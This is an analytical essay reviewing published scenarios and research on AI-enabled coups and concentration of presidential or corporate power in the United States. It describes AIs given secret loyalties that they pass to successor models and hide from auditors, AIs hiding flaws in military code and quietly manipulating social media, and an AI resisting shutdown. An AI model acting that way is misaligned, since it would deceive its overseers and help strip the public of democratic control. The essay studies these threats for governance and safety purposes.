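The appendices contain most of what Kokotajlo and colleagues say about dictatorship. Appendix R explains how someone could seize power, starting from the premise that they would first need to control the AI. A few people inside a company could give the AIs a secret loyalty and have them build it into each new generation. Alternatively, someone could openly use an official position, producing what Forethought calls singular loyalty. For example, a president could claim the right, as commander-in-chief, to command military AI. If its developers had rushed its training and stressed obedience over law, the AI might follow any order that was not flagrantly illegal.

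If the Spec openly tells the AIs to obey the chief executive, the chief executive can also order them to make the next generation secretly and completely obedient to that same person. AI 2027 says this would probably be legal, so training the first AIs to follow the law would not prevent it.

In AI 2027, someone who controlled superintelligent AIs could take power by force once AI-run drones and robots were stronger than the human army. They could also do it more slowly through politics. A president could direct the whole executive branch by replacing subordinates with loyal AIs, or with loyal people who do what the AIs tell them. The AIs could advise the president on alliances and campaigns while refusing to advise rivals or giving them subtly bad advice. Elections might continue, but the AIs would either fake them or manage public opinion so well that they didn't need to. The new ruler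 could then discard even the human allies who had helped.

Appendix R also lists defences. Developers could train AI to follow the law and test whether military systems refuse to help with a coup. In a real constitutional dispute, such systems could obey their best reading of the law or leave the matter to human soldiers. Giving many people access to the same capabilities would keep any one faction from gaining an advantage. The authors expect a fight over these measures and do not know who would win it. They refer readers to a longer report on AI-enabled coups by Forethought.

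In Appendix V of AI 2027, which covers who rules after the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee holds the real power in 2028 but leaves democratic politics mostly alone. AI 2027 says this arrangement "can't last indefinitely". It predicts that cheap AI will help people work out who governs them, and that they will demand that the committee hand back its power. The committee can then either do so or use the AIs to end democracy, possibly for good. AI 2027 also counts it as ending democracy if the committee stays hidden by denying the public honest AI.

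In the hopeful version of AI 2027, the Oversight Committee is divided, and if some members plot against democracy, others could tell the press or Congress. Congress could do little if all the AIs opposed it, but a divided committee could not turn them all to one side. Some members might then prefer to share power rather than defend the less democratic position in public, and control could pass to Congress and eventually to the voters. In the darker version, ambitious members purge their colleagues or buy them off, some of them fearing that a more open system would expose old crimes. They could ask a superintelligence for a plan that was safe, bloodless and perhaps even democratic in appearance.

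AI 2027 calls both versions plausible and gives no odds. It adds that Safer-4 could have foreseen the whole struggle, so the struggle would most likely have taken place in 2028. If so, the committee's members privately settle who will hold power in the same year as the presidential election, and the winner in November matters much less than the main story implies.

In Appendix W, the authors describe the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humanity could muddle through, with the help of luck, technical effort and "virtuous people winning power struggles", among other things. They don't recommend it, and they think its assumptions about alignment are optimistic. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a scenario about a chief executive's seizure of power, Alex Kastner calls the extreme consolidation of power in the committee a "less-than-desirable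 component" of the ending. When the team published its actual recommendations as *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both texts, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo".

### What the ending needs from American institutions

The slowdown ending needs several institutions to hold, and the authors are more open about some than about others.

| What the ending needs | Where the plot needs it | Do the authors say so? |
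|---|---|---|
| Committee members who want a fair election | The decision to give both parties the same AI advice | Yes, in Appendices V and W |
| Whistleblowers and a press free to publish | The leak of October 2027, and the threat of another in 2028 | Partly. They mention the threat but not what could silence it |
| A Congress willing to confront the administration | The same threat, and the hopeful version of Appendix V | Partly. They say that AI could make Congress powerless, but not that party loyalty could |
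| Courts that the administration obeys | The members' fear of how judges would react | No |
| An honest count, and a losing side that leaves office | November 2028 | Only in Appendix R, as something AIs could fake |

The members' restraint is the most important of these conditions. If enough of them had preferred to help the Vice President win, the AI could have run that campaign and sabotaged the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues state this condition and describe what happens if it fails. They handle this much better than Anthropic or the Centre for Future Generations.

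Congress and the courts do almost nothing in the main story after October 2027, apart from some payments that Congress votes for displaced workers. They matter mainly because committee members worry about what they might do. If members believed that the majority in Congress would protect its own president, or that the administration would ignore a court order, they would have much less reason to fear exposure, and a fair election would depend mainly on their idealism. AI 2027 does not say how much of the committee's decision to allow a fair election came from fear and how much from principle, so it is hard to tell whether members would still allow one.

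The administration's candidate wins, so AI 2027 also omits the hardest test of an election, in which the White House would have to accept defeat and hand the AI to an opponent. The scenario does not show what the committee would have done if the challenger, who wanted Congress to control the AI, had been five points ahead in October. It also does not test whether the President would obey the committee under pressure. He accepts a vote that protects his party's opponent, even though the committee's only legal basis is a contract he could seek to amend.

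In *AI 2027*, AI does nearly all the damage to American institutions, so the scenario belongs mainly with those in which AI changes democracy as the story unfolds. *AI 2027* warns that superintelligence could overwhelm Congress, but it seems to assume, without saying so, that Congress, the courts and the press are still strong enough in 2027 to frighten the people who control the superintelligence.

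Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of "AI 2027" first, from what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they then looked for the most likely path that would leave humans in control. They did not write it to show that a fair election was likely. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out such a crisis, and on comments from more than a hundred people, which is a lot of preparation for the genre. This preparation supports the general sequence of events more than it supports any prediction about how twenty particular people would treat an election.

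### Criticism of the politics

In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* (August 2025), the pseudonymous blogger SE Gyges sharply criticises the scenario's politics. Gyges finds the slowdown ending very vague about who controls the AI, and complains that the story "flirts with authoritarian ideas" and then backs away from them. Gyges argues that if Kokotajlo and his co-authors seriously fear that OpenAI is trying to establish a dictatorship, they have a duty to say so plainly and make it the focus of the story. OpenBrain is supposed to be a composite, but Gyges reads it as OpenAI, where Kokotajlo once worked, and thinks the whole plot favours that company. In the slowdown ending, the government closes OpenBrain's competitors and lets it absorb their staff and hardware.

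A commenter, S.K., replied that AI 2027 devotes two appendices to power grabs and to who rules the future. S.K. added that the government could be merging the companies rather than selling them to OpenBrain, with a struggle for control inside the merged project. Gyges answered that putting this material in collapsed appendices hides the most important point in the text. The appendices do show that AI 2027 did not avoid the subject, and they discuss it more frankly than most writing in the field. But someone who reads only the main story will see an election go well and a new era begin, and will miss the warning that the committee may already have decided to keep its power.

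Gyges also suspects that *AI 2027* was written to flatter Vice President JD Vance, since an unnamed Vice President features prominently in the story and goes on to win the presidency. A simpler explanation is that the Constitution bars the sitting president from a third term, and a vice president is an obvious candidate to follow. The portrait isn't especially flattering either, because the character gives voters a misleading answer about who controls the most powerful technology in the world. Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat, in an interview that Gyges quotes, that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause if AI began to get out of control, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. Gyges took this as evidence that the scenario had led Vance to fear China rather than AI. Another commenter was encouraged that a vice president had not dismissed a pause.

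In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader objected to treating governments as rational actors while Donald Trump is president, citing tariffs, incoherent export controls and decisions that seemed to come from ego or whim. The objection points to a real weakness in *AI 2027*. Its President listens to his advisers, bargains patiently with chief executives and shares control with a committee. The story would be very different if he refused to do any of those things.

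### Steven Veld's version with several companies

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's blog published a variant by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. The two main changes are that OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. In a comment, Kokotajlo welcomes the second change and admits that Agent-4's meek surrender was a flaw in the original slowdown ending. Veld also assumes that the American government responds somewhat more competently.

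Congress does more in this version. After a faulty AI update kills four hospital patients, it passes a law requiring companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for testing. It also spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. When a memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to examine each other. Selected congressional committees receive the full report. The President then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

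Veld expects competition to reduce the danger of power concentration, because companies that need revenue release powerful models sooner and the public notices what they can do. Yet the competition is over before the end of 2027. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power. The White House sets up another Oversight Committee of officials and executives to make important national security decisions. America's closest allies receive seats with limited votes, a check the original committee lacked, though it helps foreign governments more than American voters.

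American leaders use Elara-3 mainly for foreign policy. They share access to it with countries that agree to inspections. When Agent-4, now running in a dozen countries, helps bring the world close to war, they follow Elara-3's advice to negotiate. The resulting arms control treaty again conceals a division of outer space between the AIs. Only the highest levels of the American government know about this division, which gives three-quarters of space to the misaligned AIs. Elara-3 later helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, and countries join a world government led by the United States.

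Veld's story mentions neither the 2028 election nor any use of Elara-3 against domestic opponents. Veld writes that the government acts "more and more effectively to advance its own interests" once it starts consulting Elara-3, but he does not distinguish the country's interests from those of the people in office. He does make that distinction for other countries. When Agent-4 looks for foreign governments willing to run it, it tells the more corruptible leaders that it can also serve their personal and political gain. Elara-3 could do the same for an American president, though none asks it to in the story.

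## Scenarios in which someone uses AI to stage a coup

Several members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* think about seizing power, but none dares to try. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* how an attempt could succeed, even in an established democracy. They expect the plotter to be the head of a frontier AI project, a head of state or a military official, though they make no claim about how many people in those jobs would want to seize power. Forethought published the report on 15 April 2025, and much of the later writing on the subject builds on it.

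### The power to refuse

Like Stead and Hobbs, Davidson and colleagues start from a ruler's dependence on soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse to cooperate. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals made it public and did Nixon serious political damage.

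Their second premise is that AI could do the work of all these people. They mean future AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running public services, persuading people and breaking into computers, along with robots that can replace soldiers. They expect the largest AI company to have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used each calculation as efficiently as a brain does, one company could run between a million and ten billion artificial workers.

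Third, institutions would have to give AI the jobs in which people can now refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to push armed forces towards this, and they expect some leaders to want staff who don't argue, though better technology does not guarantee the change. AI would not have to replace everyone, because a small group can carry out a coup if other forces stay out of the way. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

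The last premise is that the AI would obey the plotter. In episode 46 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Davidson said that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be too, so a president planning a coup would get little help from them. An automated army would have whatever loyalties its developers had trained into it.

If all four premises hold, people can no longer protect a democracy by refusing to help with a coup. Courts and elections would also lose much of their power, because a ruling or a vote count only matters if somebody acts on it. The last premise is the least certain, since developers could still train military AI to refuse illegal orders.

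### Loyalty and access

Of the three risk factors that Davidson and his co-authors identify, singular loyalty, meaning AI systems' loyalty to one leader, suits a president best because it requires no secrecy. In one of their examples, which resembles the commander-in-chief case in *AI 2027*, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations. In another, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts yield to pressure.

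Davidson told AXRP that the framers of the Constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military. But they wrote no rule for a robot army, and he was not confident that a line-by-line reading would prohibit one that was personally loyal to the president. A general is in a weaker position than a president to secure that kind of loyalty. Davidson thought the people who buy and set up the software would have more influence over its loyalties than the officers who command it.

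The head of an AI company might train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, because they control the training but have no public authority to demand the systems' obedience. Today this would take a lot of skilled work, and other employees would probably notice. Davidson and colleagues expect it to become easier once AI systems do most of the research and few humans watch them. As in *AI 2027*, each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next, until the armed forces bought a system that had inherited it.

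The loyalty would also have to stay secret. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that somebody might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Davidson and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. Outsiders might therefore catch a secret loyalty, but only if the company gives them the training data, which may be the plotter's decision.

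Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI. The head of an AI company has this access by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily in the company to get it. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading projects to shrink because the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by about two and a half each year. The first company to automate its research might also gain a large lead over the others. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the four months after full automation. Access could also narrow within a company if the chief executive no longer needs human researchers and can demand a version of the AI that never refuses an order.

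In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) find that the governance of AI used only by its developer "appears absent". They warn that a company could gather power undetected until it disrupts democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

The case for concentration is less secure than the case for loyalty, and Davidson and colleagues list evidence against it. In a dataset of the most expensive models, four groups trained such models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed for a given level of performance also falls about threefold each year. They judge these trends weaker than the pressures towards a few projects, but the industry changes quickly, so that could change.

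### Military AI and older methods

Davidson and colleagues derive two groups of paths to a coup from these risk factors, with different paths favouring different plotters. Plotters use military AI in the first group, and use AI to assist familiar kinds of coups and backsliding in the second.

| Path | What makes it possible | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one person | Its rules put a leader's orders above the law | A president |
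| Military AI is secretly loyal | The armed forces depend on one company's AI | A company head |
| Someone hijacks military AI | One group has far better hacking ability than the defenders | A company head, or a president or officers with sole access to that ability |
| Someone secretly builds a new force | AI can design and make weapons with few human witnesses | The head of a near-monopoly, or a president or general who abuses military procurement |
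| An elected leader removes the remaining checks | The leader has much better AI for politics and law than any opponent | A president |
| Officers seize power in the traditional way | The armed forces rely on one AI for advice | A general |

The older methods do not need robots, so they could become a danger sooner. AI might make a country less stable by causing mass unemployment and sharper political conflict. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might care less about its citizens, as governments with large oil revenues sometimes do. A president with unlimited AI staff could selectively enforce neglected laws against opponents.

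On AXRP, Davidson compared a coup by a president with one by the head of an AI company. A president can act openly and claim legal authority for each step, so there is no plot to uncover. A company head has to keep a secret while hundreds of different military systems are designed, reviewed and tested, some of them by contractors with their own AI. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own weapons. Manufacturers have needed soldiers to use the weapons, and each has had competitors. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would remove the competitors.

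*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds foreign enemies to the possible coup plotters. Hacking an automated army would be especially attractive to them because it could both deprive the defender of its weapons and give the attackers control of them.

A coup by a president seems to require the least from the technology. It needs autonomous weapons and a president who insists that they obey him or her, but no hidden training and no AI with extraordinary political skill. However, the most detailed coup scenario is about a company head.

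### Alex Kastner's quiet takeover

On 21 October 2025 the AI Futures Project published Kastner's story of a chief executive who becomes the real ruler of the United States. It reuses OpenBrain and the pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, and it makes four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI the goals they intend.
- Nobody can check an AI's goals with confidence, or nobody runs the tests that would work.
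- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The head of that company wants power and takes it when the opportunity arises.

Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because a developer who cannot tell what goals an AI has can hardly be sure it trained the AI correctly. The second assumption also removes the risk of detection that helped deter the plotters in *AI 2027*.

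In July 2027 the chief executive fears that the government will nationalise OpenBrain, stifle it with regulation or misuse its AI. He can privately use an AI that never refuses him and keeps no record of their conversations. In August he has it make the company's next model, Agent-4, secretly loyal to him. A few submissive employees give him the access he needs because he tells them he is investigating spies. The company designed its monitoring to catch spies and misbehaving AIs, not its chief executive.

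American institutions respond, in some cases sensibly. The President creates an Oversight Committee by executive order and ends the special access of OpenBrain's chief executive. By then Agent-4 is loyal to the chief executive, and it talks ambitious committee members out of their own plots. In early 2028 the President uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The heads of those companies distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and demand that their own AIs inspect his. The government allows this, but the weaker AIs find nothing, and officials attribute the remaining suspicion to envy.

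The Pentagon is reluctant to give OpenBrain's AI access to its weapons, but eventually asks it to help develop them and misses the flaws it hides in the code. The AI also runs or writes the code for most social media sites, where it quietly favours OpenBrain's chief executive. One of his allies wins the presidential election of 2028 and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, until he is making the President's decisions. Congress appears late in the story, when it passes a disastrous law and retreats at his urging, and the courts do not appear.

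In Kastner's scenario, institutions fail mainly because they act too late. The decisive act takes place inside a private company before any official has a reason to look, and every later check relies on AI that is either compromised or too weak to detect the problem. The plot requires no corrupt judges or rigged vote count, but it does depend on the government not having required outside monitoring of AI companies by August 2027. Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent such a plot, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

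Readers of the AI Futures Project scenario on the forum LessWrong questioned whether this much power could change hands so gently. One argued that slightly biased media and subtle sabotage could raise a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator perhaps tenfold, which would still leave them at only one to a hundred if they began at one to a thousand, and that a stronger push would alert the people losing power. After a reader pointed out that the AI in *AI 2027* is by then vastly better than any human at politics, the critic accepted that such an AI would probably succeed. Kastner replied that an AI only as skilled as the best human politicians might also succeed, because it could coordinate its influence over everyone at once and the chief executive would already be powerful.

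The exchange shows that Kastner also makes a fifth assumption, which he takes from *AI 2027* but does not list, that AI will become excellent at politics as well as research. If it becomes only good at politics, the second half of his story is much less likely. Davidson told AXRP that he expected AI to be very persuasive but to learn political strategy later than coding or mathematics, because a strategist has to wait a long time to find out whether a plan worked. Kastner originally wrote a military coup but dropped it because he thought an AI able to defeat the human army could probably find a less violent method.

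### The estimates and the missing president

Members of the AI Futures Project team put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming AI itself does not take over. Someone who chose 20 per cent but also saw a 50 per cent chance of an AI takeover would therefore put the overall probability at 10 per cent. The team's figures cover only a single chief executive, and Kastner says the probability is higher if small groups are included.

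Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40 per cent, for a combined 16 per cent, then wondered whether to go higher because either a president or a company could stage a coup. His estimate is not directly comparable with the team's because it covers more plotters but only one country.

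The numbers are also not independent, because Kastner draws heavily on the Forethought report and thanks all three of its authors for feedback and conversations. They are useful as a record of how seriously a small group of specialists takes the danger, but not as measurements.

In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Daniel Kokotajlo asked for further scenarios, including one with "the POTUS instead of a CEO", one about a power struggle inside a small group, and one about a contest between several equally capable companies. Nobody seems to have published a full-length version with the President since then. The nearest equivalent is a paragraph by Davidson and colleagues about an unnamed head of state who puts all frontier AI under one agency and keeps its best political and legal advice for himself. His party wins landslides. He stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, claims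 emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature without meaningful opposition.

A paragraph that short cannot show where American institutions would resist. It leaves out who runs the elections, whether the courts rule on the emergency, and why Congress lets one man keep the AI to himself. Kastner answers such questions about the chief executive in his scenario, though some of his answers are debatable. The presidential scenario needs the same detail, particularly because Davidson thinks a president faces fewer technical obstacles.

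### Coups as guesses about who will win

The claim that a small force can take a country draws on research about ordinary coups. For *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and spent about 300 hours interviewing participants. He concluded that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they want to avoid punishment and a civil war.

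Officers deciding whether to join a coup face what game theorists call a coordination game. The safe choice for each officer is to do what they expect everyone else to do, whether that is staying loyal or joining. Either outcome is stable once people expect it, even if most of them would prefer the other. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side persuaded everyone, including the plotters, that the army was deserting the coup.

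This supports the claim that someone could use AI to stage a coup without robots. If officers all consulted the same AI, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them that their colleagues had already joined the coup. Davidson and colleagues outline a military coup along these lines.

Singh's theory is less helpful for an automated army, because the history of small coups can't be used to predict what developers will instruct military AI to do. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of military AI, provided the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Human soldiers stand aside because they are guessing who will win, but the AI would stand aside because its developers had told it to. If they had trained it to defend the elected government instead, the 10 per cent would probably lose.

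The historian Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of Singh's theory but doubts that it applies everywhere. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data exclude everything before 1950. Orbach thinks shared beliefs matter more than Singh allows. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 promised their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but few could believe it once they knew Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, a coup that had been gaining support collapsed after the emperor ordered the generals to suppress it.

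Civilians can also affect whether a coup succeeds. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station and declared victory on air, as Singh would have advised. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that in a modern country neither side can silence the other.

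These objections make a coup against the present American armed forces look even harder. Soldiers who believe that their comrades will defend the Constitution will not easily believe an announcement that those comrades have all abandoned it. But this protection depends on human soldiers, and an autonomous tank has no crew that could refuse to fire on a crowd.

AI could also remove a check on coup leaders after they take power. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a military government in Ghana that handed power back because too much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. A regime that could replace uncooperative officials and workers with AI would face less of that pressure.

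### What the historical record can show

Davidson and colleagues report more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few in mature democracies. Most coups take place in countries that combine elements of democracy and autocracy.

Chile is the usual counterexample to the claim that a long democratic history prevents coups. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the 1973 coup ended 46 years of democratic rule. President Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 per cent in the congressional election that March, but the army still overthrew him. However, Chile was much poorer than the United States is now, and one case is little evidence of how often such coups happen.

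Elected leaders threaten established democracies more than generals do. Davidson's main example on AXRP was Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders removed the checks on their power. Chin and Wright found that elected leaders who attempt a self-coup usually succeed. Forecasts based only on military coups would therefore underestimate the risk from a president.

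How much the historical record should reassure us depends on why rich democracies have had so few coups. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the loyalty of soldiers. If they are right, the low rate reflects a protection that automation could remove, and it is a good guide only while humans do most of the fighting. But wealth and the number of separate institutions a plotter would have to control may also matter, and those advantages would not disappear as soon as an army bought robots. A reasonable forecaster could start with a very low probability of a coup and raise it as armed forces hand over more decisions to AI, without assuming that all the old protections fail together.

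### Could the plotter trust the AI?

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested a reason to hope that a chief executive would not use a secretly loyal AI to seize power. An AI that can hide its loyalty from everyone else could also hide its own goals from the executive, who might then be handing the country to a misaligned AI. In Filan's example, an executive who is 95 per cent sure of the AI's loyalty still has a one in twenty chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, which is a terrible bet for someone who already has a comfortable life.

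Davidson was not convinced. He said an AI may be able to deceive its makers without being inclined to, and that the company could have much better tests than outsiders do. The company could teach the AI to pass the outsiders' tests while keeping its own tests secret. He also expected secret loyalties to become possible before AI could scheme successfully on its own, because a million AI researchers designing a deception have a far easier task than one AI working out alone how to pass every test.

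He also replied that AI companies may release powerful systems despite some risk of misalignment. If an executive has already accepted a 5 per cent risk to sell the product, making the AI personally loyal may not raise that risk much. Filan answered that a plotter would also have to spread the AI more widely and give it more power than the company otherwise would. Davidson agreed that this was a good point. A company seriously worried about misalignment would keep its AI out of the armed forces and so could not use it for a coup, but he doubted that the companies would be that worried.

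One of Kastner's critics on LessWrong raised the related danger that the plot requires an AI that can pass on hidden goals of any kind, because a secretly loyal AI has to get its loyalty past the company's monitors and into its successor. Kastner writes that a coup with a loyal AI would look the same from the outside as one in which the AI is using the chief executive. He hopes this will deter people, since they would need unreasonable confidence to go ahead.

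An AI's misalignment protects democracy only if it deters the president before the coup. Davidson pointed out that a president who knew the AI was misaligned would not give it an army, but one who wrongly thought it was loyal would go ahead. The coup could then succeed, and if the AI later removed the president, that would change who ruled but would not save the elected government.

People who attempt coups are also unlikely to be the most cautious. Filan's executive has a pleasant life to lose, but a president facing electoral defeat or prosecution might accept much worse odds. Such a president would probably know less about the AI than the people who built it, and might rely on their assurance that it was safe.

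## Scenarios in which the presidency outgrows its checks without a coup

Several writers think AI could let a president gain much the same power as a coup would, by giving ordinary orders to an unusually obedient government. The president would face less risk than people who attempt a coup, who could go to prison even if their AI obeyed them. In these writers' accounts, Americans keep voting, Congress keeps sitting and nobody openly breaks the law, but the votes and hearings affect less and less of what the government does. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, asked whether Americans might one day wake up in a constitutional autocracy that had arrived "not through a coup, but through code".

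### What slows a president down

Alan Rozenshtein is a University of Minnesota law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department. His title refers to unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court increasingly accepts the theory, but Rozenshtein thinks the law was never the main obstacle to that control. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies. Career officials can delay, misread guidance or quietly resist, and sometimes they don't know what the president wants. Even a diligent president has attention for perhaps thirty issues and leaves the rest to subordinates.

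Rozenshtein expects AI to remove this limit by acting as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it could predict what the president would want. Agencies would then run every memo and recommendation through the model. The president would in effect have an opinion on each wetlands permit and organic food label. To keep the model accurate, the president would occasionally check a few of its answers. Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein about the lecture, compares such a system to an "oracle".

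Part of this has a modest precedent. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later used AI to assess whether their work was critical. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could be used to look for dissent or disloyalty, though he gives no evidence that it has been.

His other four mechanisms would widen what a president can do:

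- AI-driven attacks could keep the country in a near-permanent emergency, with surveillance that stays on after each crisis.
- Automated enforcement could catch every breach of laws that Congress wrote expecting prosecutors to overlook minor cases.
- Government messages could swamp public debate, because the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
- Military AI could finish an operation before Congress heard of it, and both official secrecy and the model's own opacity would hinder any investigation.

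The emergency mechanism looks weaker now than when Rozenshtein gave the lecture in October 2025, because the Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs four months later. Rozenshtein had mentioned the tariffs as a current use of emergency powers, and he said courts defer almost automatically when a president invokes national security and an emergency.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) examines more closely why officials resist. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute those who comply, and people have moral limits. None of these reasons applies to an AI system unless somebody builds in a substitute. Leaks would also become rarer. Americans learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up, whereas engineers will necessarily design government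 AI to keep secrets. Officials might give their most controversial work to AI for that reason. Outsiders might not even be able to tell that the government was responsible for an AI agent's actions online.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect the president to gain power relative to Congress and the courts, probably even if all three adopt equally good AI. The executive runs far more programmes, so it has more work to automate. It can also act as a unit, while members of Congress must first agree with one another and usually split along party lines.

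Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, agrees that AI could concentrate presidential power but thinks Rozenshtein is wrong about which way information would flow. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he argues that the greater change would be sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office, which would advise the president personally. He finds few legal limits on such a model. Most federal rules on AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president does not have to follow. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep some of the model's records.

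O'Keefe and colleagues don't think the United States is a healthy democracy at present, though all of this could happen to one. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a fuller version of their agenda, lists twelve recent strains on the constitutional order, including mass firings of inspectors general, prosecutions of political opponents on dubious legal theories, and pressure on AI companies to remove safeguards against government misuse. The agenda therefore treats American democracy as already weakened and AI as something that could weaken it further, a combination found in few of the longer scenarios.

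### An order that needs four hundred officials

Rozenshtein gives as one example a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts enforcement. A variation with invented numbers shows what could change without human staff.

Suppose a president orders the Department of Homeland Security to treat everyone whose visa extension is still pending as having overstayed. The department's lawyers think a court will probably reject this reading of the law. The order covers 400,000 people. The department assigns 400 officers, who each review ten files and send ten notices a day, so the work will take 100 working days.

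One lawyer objects in writing. A records manager asks what authority the department has to merge two databases. Some officers put difficult files at the bottom of the pile, and one sends the order to a reporter, so the people affected find out in time to sue. Three weeks after the work starts, a judge blocks the order. By then the officers have sent 60,000 notices, and the other 340,000 people never receive one.

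A capable AI model drafts the legal justification, merges the databases and sends all 400,000 notices overnight. Perhaps a dozen people know about the order beforehand. The judge still rules after three weeks and the president still obeys, but by then employers have dismissed some of the recipients and some families have left the country. The court can cancel the notices, but it cannot easily restore the lost jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people harmed this way would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is especially hard to get from the federal government.

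The president obeys the court in both versions, so counting defied court orders would not reveal a problem. The versions differ in how much the government can do before the court acts.

Once the notices were issued, the department would still need thousands of officers to arrest 400,000 people, and those officers could refuse. Rozenshtein assumes that immigration officers would carry out the algorithm's instructions blindly, which leaves out much of this difficulty. Until robots can make arrests, AI would add most to a president's power where the government can hurt someone by changing a record, such as by stopping a payment or suspending a licence.

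### Hadshar's story of elections that stop mattering

Rose Hadshar co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, but she gives more weight than Davidson does to slower processes. She discussed them in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Qureshi asked whether democracy would have to collapse for a few wealthy people to control the world, and Hadshar said it would in spirit, though not necessarily in form.

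Hadshar sketched how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe.

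Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* gives a more detailed scenario, in which a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. The government, afraid of China, merges American AI development into Project Fortress, under an Oversight Council of officials and executives that resembles the committee in *AI 2027*. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the two companies' executives have no need to seize control of the council outright, though they could.

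Hadshar thinks three processes could combine to produce such an outcome. People could use AI to seize institutions, the very wealthy could buy influence over them, and the public could lose the ability to understand what was happening. The third matters because extreme concentration of power would leave nearly everyone worse off, including most people who are powerful now, so they would have reason to resist it. They might not resist if their news and advice came from the systems causing it.

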